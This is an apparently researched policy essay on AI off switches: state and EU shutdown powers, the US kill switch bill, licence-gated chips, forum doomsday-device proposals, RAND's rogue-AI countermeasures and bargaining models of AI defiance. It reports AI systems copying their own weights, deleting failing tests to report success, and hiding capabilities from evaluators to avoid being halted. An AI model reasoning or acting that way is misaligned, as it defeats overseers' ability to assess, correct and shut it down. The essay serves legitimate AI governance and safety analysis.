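On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, including ways to ensure that companies or the state could shut down a dangerous model. He appointed a panel of four: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order also sped up two new laws on independent AI auditors.

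The resulting report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

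The state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Using the power as a backstop would keep the state out of incidents that a company handles well. It would also delay the state's response, because officials would first have to establish that the company has refused, and a company could avoid an outright refusal by promising to act soon.

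Several of the other recommendations concern the trigger. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days allowed under current state law and proposed in the federal bill. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut a large system down, which is better evidence than a written plan. The panel also suggested that officials could assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would not depend on the companies for work. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI labs.

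None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". California may be freer than Congress to give that authority to people who could resist political pressure, since *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's control of federal agencies. A proposed state ballot initiative called for an independent California AI Safety Commission with power to regulate frontier AI companies.

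### Recalling a model in Europe

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) to comply with its legal duties or reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

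The European procedure is slower than the one in the American bill and leaves more room for negotiation. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This gives the provider a reason to cooperate early but makes the penalty less certain.

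For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. Ignoring exchange rates, the American fine for defying an order would reach that total after 15 days and keep growing. But the maximum European fine rises with turnover, so a very large developer could not dismiss it as easily.

European law would also have been of limited use in the July break-in. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing on a model before its release, so it might not have covered the unreleased model. Even if it had, a recall from the European market does not require the provider to delete the weights or stop running the model elsewhere.

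### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the bill expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A similar bill has already failed once in the Senate. In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the attempt does not show how a majority would have voted. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill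 Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Paul cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better.

The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. House Democrats have also chosen Lieu as their caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump said before the November election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

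On 19 November three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Congress also has to decide whether states can set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, originally barred states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. A revised outline would let more protective state laws stand. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can strengthen, which would leave room for California's plan.

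### Unclear triggers and misuse of power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who would use one, but its triggers require very different levels of harm. Unintended conduct has to kill ten people or cause $100 million in damage, while concealment and the pursuit of an unintended goal require no harm.

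An AI system that deletes a failing software test to report success is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If a popular model carried out 50 million tasks a day and did something like this in one of every million, its developer would have 50 possible incidents to report daily. The Secretary would ignore nearly all of them. Neither companies nor AI systems could easily predict which one would lead to a shutdown, so the threat would do little to deter an AI.

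Lieu argues generally that Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements may need revisiting as the technology changes. This is a good reason not to fix a computing threshold in law, but a weaker reason to leave the triggers broad, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and technologies but not to the definition of a covered incident. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the same concern about California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", which depend on judgment rather than measurement.

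A vague trigger also makes the power easier to abuse. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and all three work for the president. An administration could shut down a company it disliked over a trivial incident, or spare a company it favoured after a serious incident. Foreign governments also have reason to worry, because many people outside the United States use American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

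The sponsors reply that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. The June block partly supports them, because it showed that officials could already cut off a model under a law written for another purpose. The bill would require proportionality, a report to Congress and court review. But it would leave the older power in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls.

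### Services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more practical concern for businesses. A company that has built its customer service or accounting on a model could lose that model within hours of an order. The bill requires developers to notify users only "to the extent practicable" and guarantees users no time to prepare.

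The sponsors' answer is to let officials slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or suspend particular accounts before shutting it down. The Secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help companies win customers: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He may be right about ordinary failures, where a quick partial shutdown prevents a worse one. The argument is less convincing for a model that hospitals and banks cannot replace, because even a shutdown that works perfectly would disrupt them. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations find out in advance what would break and practise the shutdown. Practice would also give officials a realistic idea of the damage, which they might otherwise overestimate and use as a reason not to act.

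### Copies beyond reach

An order to a developer works only on computers the developer controls. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the company obeys. Lieu's case for urgency concerns closed-weight models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. In August he said that advanced models of this kind were already carrying out unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The developer can usually switch off every copy of a closed-weight model, unless someone steals the weights or the AI copies them elsewhere.

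The bill counts an AI's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. The developer may take 15 days to report it, and by then the AI could be running on computers nobody has identified.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a kill switch law premature. According to Giella, he told NBC News that AI systems could not yet take over computers by themselves and resist being switched off, and he wants policymakers to require monitoring instead. But if he is right that developers can still switch their systems off, a kill switch law could work as intended. Its main use would be against a developer that could stop a model but was unwilling to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, says no law currently guarantees that developers can shut their systems down.

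Officials have to find an escaped copy of an AI system before they can stop it, so monitoring would help. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct the government's standards institute to develop ways of tracking AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, and revoking their access. These standards would make it easier for the owner of a computer network to lock out an unknown agent, even if its developer could no longer recall it. They would not stop an agent from running on computers whose owner had chosen to let it in.

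## Dead-man's switches proposed for AI

A dead-man's switch goes off when a signal stops arriving, so unlike a kill switch law, it doesn't depend on an official to give an order and a developer to obey it. Engineers and policy researchers have designed AI chips that would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their permission to run. Other people, mostly on internet forums, have suggested switches that would destroy something an AI values if it killed or overpowered humanity. If a chip stopped by mistake, renewing its permission would restart it, but nobody could undo the damage from a destructive switch.

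### Chips that need permission

Developers run their most capable models on specialised chips in data centres. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed adding a security module to each of these chips. The module would disable the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its licence. The most immediate use would be enforcing American export controls, since a smuggled chip would become useless once its licence expired.

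Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version:

1. The chip's owner asks a regulator for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number, and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock.) The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
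3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If so, the chip adds the cycles to its allowance and runs normally while it counts down.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until it gets one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder result, in which the chip runs at reduced capacity after the licence expires.

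These designs disable a chip when a permission signal stops arriving, because an "off" signal might never arrive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch, since the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the same reason for building a "deadman's switch" into the chip. His design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which checks for permission separately and controls a simple but essential operation. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

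The Soviet Perimeter system responded to a loss of contact only if its sensors had also registered an explosion. A licensed chip would stop after a loss of contact alone, so a breakdown at the regulator's office would have the same effect as a refusal to renew the licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give people time to restore contact. He also recommends keeping backups of the signing keys in several places, because the chips would stop permanently if every copy were lost.

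### Who would refuse to sign

An expiring licence reverses the default, as the UN's snapback procedure did, but it doesn't bind the regulator. The regulator can leave an offence unpunished by signing the next licence, which is as easy as pressing the cancel button in the first section. A regulator with the humans' payoffs from the threat game would sign it.

Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a share of them such as two thirds, in case someone steals one regulator's key. This would also change how believable the punishment is. Suppose licences last a month and each regulator independently has a 70 percent chance of renewing after an offence. In an ordinary month, each has a 1 percent chance of accidentally failing to sign.

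| Signatures needed | Chance that the licence lapses after an offence | Chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One regulator's | 30 percent | 11 percent |
| Any two of three | 22 percent | 0.4 percent |
| All three | 66 percent | 30 percent |

The AI in the threat game complies if it thinks punishment is more than 60 percent likely. Only the unanimous rule makes punishment that likely, and it would also stop innocent users' chips in almost one year out of three. Requiring two signatures out of three protects best against accidents but deters less than a single regulator would. A week's overlap between licences would help under any of these rules because officials could correct an oversight without becoming more lenient, but it would also give a misaligned AI another week to run.

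Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting governments or international bodies halt AI development by withholding licences. An international body might be less attached to any one company's model than a national regulator, but its members could disagree about whether an offence had occurred.

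The harm to people would depend on what else the chips were used for. A licence applies to a chip, but a large AI service runs on thousands of chips and may share them with other customers. A regulator that wanted to punish one AI would have to know which chips it used, and anyone else who relied on those chips would lose service too.

A regulator could probably convince an AI that the mechanism works by letting the licences lapse on a test cluster and publishing the results. The AI would have more reason to doubt that officials would withhold licences from a system that millions of people were using.

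### A timer on the power supply

The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes a mechanical timer that cuts the electricity to a cluster of AI chips unless a person resets it, for example once a week. The device needs no new chips, and if it cuts the power by mistake, somebody resets it. According to the post, such a switch probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The post recommends it for the less capable systems that would come first.

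The author thinks companies might accept such switches because they don't expect them to be triggered, and applies the same reasoning to regulation. AI companies would resist a law that made them all pause for an audit every year, but they might agree in advance to be audited after a serious incident, with the company responsible halting its work until the audit was over. This is plausible, since both parties in Congress accepted the 2011 sequester while hoping to avoid it. But people who agree to a penalty because they never expect to face it may try to cancel it once it applies, as Congress did.

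A commenter warns that a trusted employee with access to the switch could blackmail the AI by threatening to let it lose power unless it did him private favours. If any one of ten employees could reset the timer, no single employee could make that threat. But then one lenient employee could keep a defiant AI running.

### What exists and what is only a design

Much of the basic technology is already in use. CNAS points out that iPhones use on-chip security to keep out unauthorised applications, and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has tampered with the chips in its data centres. Some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. But commercial security features rarely have to withstand attacks by a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to strengthen them.

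In 2024 Petrie thought his simpler version could reach existing chips within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls them. Designs that build the switch into the chip are further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms and classed secure counting of a chip's operations, which a licence needs, as a plausible idea without a working prototype. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe their more elaborate version, in which a separate processor supervises the AI chip, as a "proposed technology".

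Ansari reports that the technology, once ready, would take about four more years to reach enough chips to matter. On these estimates, work begun at the end of 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill about where chips are rather than whether they run. It would require exporters to be able to check that advanced chips had not reached banned destinations. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, and the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement.

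The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If the industry resists a rule that only locates its chips, it will probably resist more strongly a rule that can stop them.

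### The Off Switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, believes that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two MIRI researchers, calls for an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop dangerous AI development when it chose to. Using it would begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely.

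Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for a Halt should want the ability to start one. That ability does not exist yet, and their research agenda lists the features it would need as an open question. Chip licences could form part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers simpler measures, such as unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by measuring the site's power use. Operators could also unplug only the AI chips. Unplugging everything would harm anyone who relied on other computers in the building, so the document recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important equipment.

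Governments would have to decide to use the Off Switch, so it would not be automatic. It is also meant for containment. A Halt would stop obedient and defiant systems alike, so the prospect of one would give an AI no reason to comply. An AI that expected a Halt whatever it did might even have a reason to act first. Governments could use the same infrastructure to punish a particular system if they made the shutdown depend on that system's behaviour.

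### Threatening what the AI wants

A few forum writers want a switch that would make an AI's victory over humanity worthless. In one version, people would implant devices in a random selection of the population before a superintelligence existed. A device would fire if its carrier died in a way that was unlikely in normal life but likely in an AI takeover. It would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic weapons or anything else that caused enough havoc. The AI would know about the scheme, and the author hopes it would keep everyone alive and happy rather than risk the damage.

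Another writer imagines astronauts on an asteroid who would send self-replicating machines to consume the Earth if the Earth's lights went out. Yet another proposes that developers give the AI one overriding wish, such as preserving a painting on the Moon, and connect the switches to a device that would burn the painting.

These proposals assume that the AI weighs losses and risks carefully, and that it could keep humans alive while giving up little of what it could achieve. Suppose sparing humanity means giving up 0.1 percent of its goals, and the switches would destroy 10 percent of them. Sparing humanity is then the better choice if the AI sees more than a 1 percent chance that the threat is real. But if it estimates that the switches would destroy only 0.05 percent of its goals, even certain punishment would not deter it.

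The painting proposal also requires developers to give an AI a lasting goal of their choice. Its author acknowledges the objection that developers who could do this might as well give the AI a wish not to kill people, but replies that a simple wish would be easier to specify than human values, which people disagree about. That may be right, but developers would still have to be sure that the AI had acquired the wish and that it outweighed everything else the AI wanted.

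An automatic switch would solve the credibility problem that Kahn's doomsday machine was meant to solve, because after a real extinction nobody would be left to back out of the threat. In that case it would also harm no one, since everyone it could kill would already be dead. But if people had survived the takeover, or if the alarm was false, the switch would kill the people it was meant to protect. Like Kahn's machine, it would fail his test of controllability.

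Anyone who could cause the kind of death that triggers a device, including terrorists and enemy armies, could also set off the randomised version. Its detectors would have to distinguish an AI attack from an earthquake, an epidemic or an ordinary war. Devices could also misfire. If 1,000 people carried devices, each device had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misfiring in a given year, and one signal was enough to set off the switch, the chance of an accidental catastrophe would be about 1 percent a year.

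An AI would have little reason to believe any of these threats today, because it could read the proposals but would find no evidence that anyone had built the switches. Building them in secret would not help because, as Strangelove points out in the film, a doomsday machine can't deter anyone who doesn't know it exists.

A gentler forum proposal is to keep AI dependent on people. If humanity vanished now, AI systems would eventually stop as power grids and data centres broke down. Governments could preserve this dependence by handing critical infrastructure over to AI slowly and having some data centres designed to need human workers. In Schelling's terms, telling an AI about this would be a warning rather than a threat, because the shutdown would happen without anyone having to carry it out. The arrangement also can't be triggered by mistake. But it gives the AI a reason only to keep people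 alive, not to leave them in charge, and that reason will weaken as robots take over maintenance.

### Three last resorts

The forum writers say little about whether their weapons would work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines whether three emergency measures would work. He considers what the United States might do, alone and at short notice, against a hypothetical AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. He excludes attempts to deter or coerce the AI, so he treats all three measures as containment.

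| Measure | Harm to people | Who could set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war | The US president |
| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption to finance, emergency services and industry | The US government, if it could control network operators in many countries |
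| Programs that compete with the AI for computing power, or hunt it down | Disrupted computers, and perhaps a second AI out of control | Whoever had built them |

Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. Nobody can know how much equipment the explosions would disable without setting them off. The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, who would also need electricity and communications. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike, and they might retaliate. He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

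The internet has no central off switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in time. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but people would still have to remove the AI from infected computers and coordinate that work without the internet.

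He thinks defensive programs are the most likely of the three to work, though they are still speculative. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. It could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to take computing power wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win.

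In the emergency Vermeer describes, people would want to stop the AI even if doing so deterred nobody, so the AI would have more reason to doubt their ability than their will. Suppose it saw an 80 percent chance that they would release a hunter, and a 30 percent chance that the hunter would succeed if released. It would then put its chance of being stopped at 24 percent, far below the 60 percent needed in the threat game.

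For a smaller offence, such as copying its own weights without permission, the AI would also doubt that humans were willing to carry out the threat, because no president would set off 150 nuclear weapons over that.

### Automatic for accidents, deliberate for adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches the response to the cause of the problem. In an accident, no AI is trying to escape control. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that people cannot intervene before supplies run out. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets or shut down nuclear reactors. The circuit-breakers interrupt the process, and people restart the systems after checking them.

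An adversarial AI deliberately resists control and adapts to what people do. He recommends responding to it with escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe measures. Higher officials must authorise each step, and they keep it in place until they have confirmed the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of response by severity.

| Class | After an accident | Against an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
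| 0: affects one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a joint international response |
| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries | Cutting off power and industrial production, despite catastrophic harm |

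As a guide, officials should use a measure only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measure would. A Class 0 response might inconvenience one company's customers. A Class 2 response would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so officials would need very strong evidence and approval from the highest political leaders. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do too much harm.

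He allows for exceptions, such as circuit-breakers with extreme thresholds, which might be useful if people had lost the ability to respond. He adds in a footnote that infrastructure may need a standing procedure for shutting it down without further orders when nobody can reach those in charge. That would be a dead-man's switch much like Perimeter, and it would be dangerous if a loss of communications alone could trigger it. A solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack that cut communications might then also cut the power when people needed it to recover.

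The scheme is odd as a deterrent because it automates the response to accidents, which can't be deterred, and leaves the response to an adversary to officials who may back down. Gruetzemacher has a good reason for this, since a mistaken Class 2 shutdown could be worse than most AI incidents. But it makes the threat against an adversarial AI only as credible as the officials' willingness to carry it out.

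The scheme also depends on telling the two kinds of incident apart, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection for later work. In the first minutes of an emergency, people may not know whether they face runaway competition between trading programs or an AI seizing resources on purpose. They could safely use a circuit-breaker first in either case if it affected only one data centre, because it would do limited harm and give them time to investigate.

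### Preparing for a shutdown

Gruetzemacher would address the credibility problem by making a shutdown less harmful. An AI planning to seize control may expect leaders to be reluctant to cut off networks or power, because so many people would suffer. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would reduce the suffering, so leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown and the AI would have more reason to expect one. The backup provision in the AI Kill Switch Act would have a similar effect for a single service.

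Preparing for a shutdown could make leaders much more willing to order one. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI takeover would do 100 units of harm, and that a shutdown would prevent it but do 60 units of harm itself. Leaders who want to minimise expected harm would order the shutdown only if they thought the chance of a takeover was above 60 percent. If preparation cut the shutdown's harm to 20 units, they would order it at any chance above 20 percent, without needing a commitment device. To avoid a shutdown, the AI would then have to keep their estimate below 20 percent instead of 60.

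But leaders who act on weaker evidence will be wrong more often. In the example, preparation cuts the harm from each mistaken shutdown to a third, so mistakes would do more harm overall only if they became more than three times as common. Even then, the threat might be worth the extra harm if it prevented a takeover. Unlike a doomsday machine, food reserves and backup power also help in wars, epidemics and natural disasters.

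Gruetzemacher also wants to limit what an escaped AI could do. Robots could need regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled systems, which would extend the idea of an expiring licence beyond chips. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that people control and that no cyberattack alone could bypass. These measures would mainly help contain an AI, but an AI that knew of them would also see less to gain from defiance.

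He considers such preparation easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings. He also says that the public cannot tell how well the US government has planned for a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Even good plans would add little to deterrence if they stayed secret. Stocked warehouses and public shutdown drills would be better evidence of preparation, because an AI could learn of them and a government would be unlikely to pay for them as a bluff.

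## Whether a binding threat could restrain a stronger AI

Food reserves and backup power can make people more willing to carry out a threat against an AI. But an AI that fully believes the threat might still defy it if obeying would be worse for the AI than the punishment. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have begun to model when this would happen. Most treat humans and AI as two parties bargaining over resources, and they disagree mainly about whether AI will keep needing anything that people supply.

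### Bargaining with a party that is getting stronger

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), asks why AI and humanity would fight at all, when fighting destroys resources both could use. He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's model, in which war happens when bargaining fails. Suppose two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. A war would destroy 20 percent of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 0.4 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. They fight only if they disagree about who would win, or cannot trust each other to keep to a deal.

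Goldstein thinks both problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. Tests measure an AI's abilities poorly, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and each side might bluff. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1, and war would leave the winner with 0.8 and the loser with nothing. If the AI believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning and the humans believe they have a 60 percent chance, the AI expects 0.56 from war and the humans expect 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Similarly, an AI that is confident it can disable a retaliation device will ignore it, however firmly its owners have committed to using it.

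It is hard to trust the AI to keep a deal because it is likely to keep getting stronger. Suppose the pot is renewed every year for ten years, and a war this year would settle who gets it in all of them. War is then worth 4 to each side, and an even split would be worth 5. But suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent from next year. It could then get 0.72 a year by fighting, so it would leave humans at most 0.28 in any deal. Even if it gave them the whole pot this year, they would end up with at most 3.52 (1 + 9 × 0.28), so they would do better to fight now and get 4. The AI might foresee this and strike first. Both would have preferred the even split, but the AI would have reason to break a promise to keep to it once it was stronger.

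A commitment device that held the AI to its promise would solve this. Goldstein points out that the most obvious one, an off switch, is hard to bargain over because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and can expect worse terms in every later bargain.

The argument is less worrying if AI improves gradually. Goldstein cites Fearon's view that rational parties can often keep renegotiating as power slowly shifts. But Goldstein expects sudden jumps, partly because some abilities have appeared abruptly in larger models and partly because AI may speed up its own improvement.

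Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a conflict limited. Countries at war have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so neither side would have an obvious way to answer an attack in kind. An AI that cannot tell where a punishment will stop may treat even a small one as the start of an all-out attack. Goldstein suggests borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for acts of war. A list for AI might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

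Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks we can learn little from bargaining models about a far stronger AI, just as we can learn little from them about people who step on anthills.

### How large the threat has to be

Mohseni (2026) models the stronger AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks when humans would be at least as well off with advanced AI as they were before it.

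In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI turns its part into output, meaning whatever its goals value. Two numbers matter most:

- x_h is the share of resources that humans need in order to be as well off as they were before AI.
- γ (gamma) is the loss humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a share of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

An AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them loses the share x_h of its output if it leaves them that share, and loses γ if it refuses. It will therefore leave them as well off as before only if γ is greater than x_h. The table assumes that humans need 20 percent of resources and can destroy 10 units of output.

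| AI's possible output | Cost to the AI of leaving humans 20 percent | γ | Is the threat large enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 50 | 10 | 0.2 | No, the AI loses the same either way |
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 | No |

The threat is the same size in every row, but it matters less to an AI that produces more. A more binding commitment would not help in the last row, because the calculation already assumes that the humans will carry out the threat. The threat is weaker still if the AI doubts that the punishment would work. If the AI in the first row gave the punishment only a 30 percent chance of working, it would expect to lose 3 units by refusing and 4 by complying, so it would refuse.

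A threat that fails this test can still be useful. The AI in the last row would give up as much as 10 percent of resources, half of what humans need, to avoid losing 10 units.

Even a threat that passes the test doesn't guarantee humans their 20 percent, because a conflict would hurt them too. If they would lose half of what they had before AI in a conflict, an AI that bargained hard could offer them slightly more than half, and they would do better to accept. If a commitment device bound humans to carry out the punishment whenever they received less than 20 percent, the AI in the first row would have to choose between losing 4 units and losing 10. A commitment device can therefore get humans better terms if their threat is large enough, but it cannot make up for a threat that is too small.

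Mohseni concludes that people should build devices that bind AI while people can still halt the move to more capable, independent systems. Later, the AI would have more power over the terms and might outwit whatever was meant to enforce them.

### What the result assumes

The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. This is plausible for a fixed stock of weapons, but less so for the chip licences described in the previous section. If regulators could stop half of the chips an AI runs on, they would threaten roughly half of its output, however large that became. They would keep this power until the AI could make its own chips or get them from someone who ignored the licences. Mohseni also finds that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several competing groups, they undercut one another and none of them has any leverage.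 Two rival countries that both made advanced chips would therefore need a common licence.

The worked example also keeps x_h, the share of resources people need, fixed, although AI might help people do more with less. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, this share is inversely proportional to how productively people use resources. If their productivity rose fivefold while the AI's output grew from 20 to 100, they would need only 4 percent. The AI would still give up 4 units by leaving them that much, so a threat to destroy 10 would still be enough. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. This seems right in the long run, but it leaves open how long the threat would remain large enough to work.

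A third assumption is that the AI doesn't need people at all. If it depends on them a little, that dependence can make up for a weak threat. Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with human help and 85 without it. It would lose 25 units by breaking off relations, including the 10 that humans could destroy, but only 20 by leaving them 20 percent of resources.

The AI might also care about people. Mohseni measures this on a scale from 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, to 1, for one that cares only about human welfare. In simulations where humans had no threat to make and the AI was highly independent and in a strong bargaining position, the median level of care required for it to leave people alone was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. These figures depend on the units and ranges Mohseni chose, but the gap is large. An AI with limited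 ambitions would need much less goodwill, and might not want people's resources.

### A rule that halts every capable AI

Mohseni shows how a rule that halts AI for being capable, such as OpenAI's rule for Critical models, could be self-defeating. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 10, and evaluators detect 60 percent of attempts to hide an ability. If the AI shows what it can do, people halt it and it gets 0. If it hides its ability, it gets 4 on average, minus whatever it loses by hiding. It will therefore hide if that loss is less than 4.

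An AI with good intentions would also hide its ability if it wanted to keep running. Evaluators who caught an AI doing this would therefore learn nothing about whether it was misaligned. A low score would also be poor evidence that a system was weak, since every highly capable system would be trying to score low.

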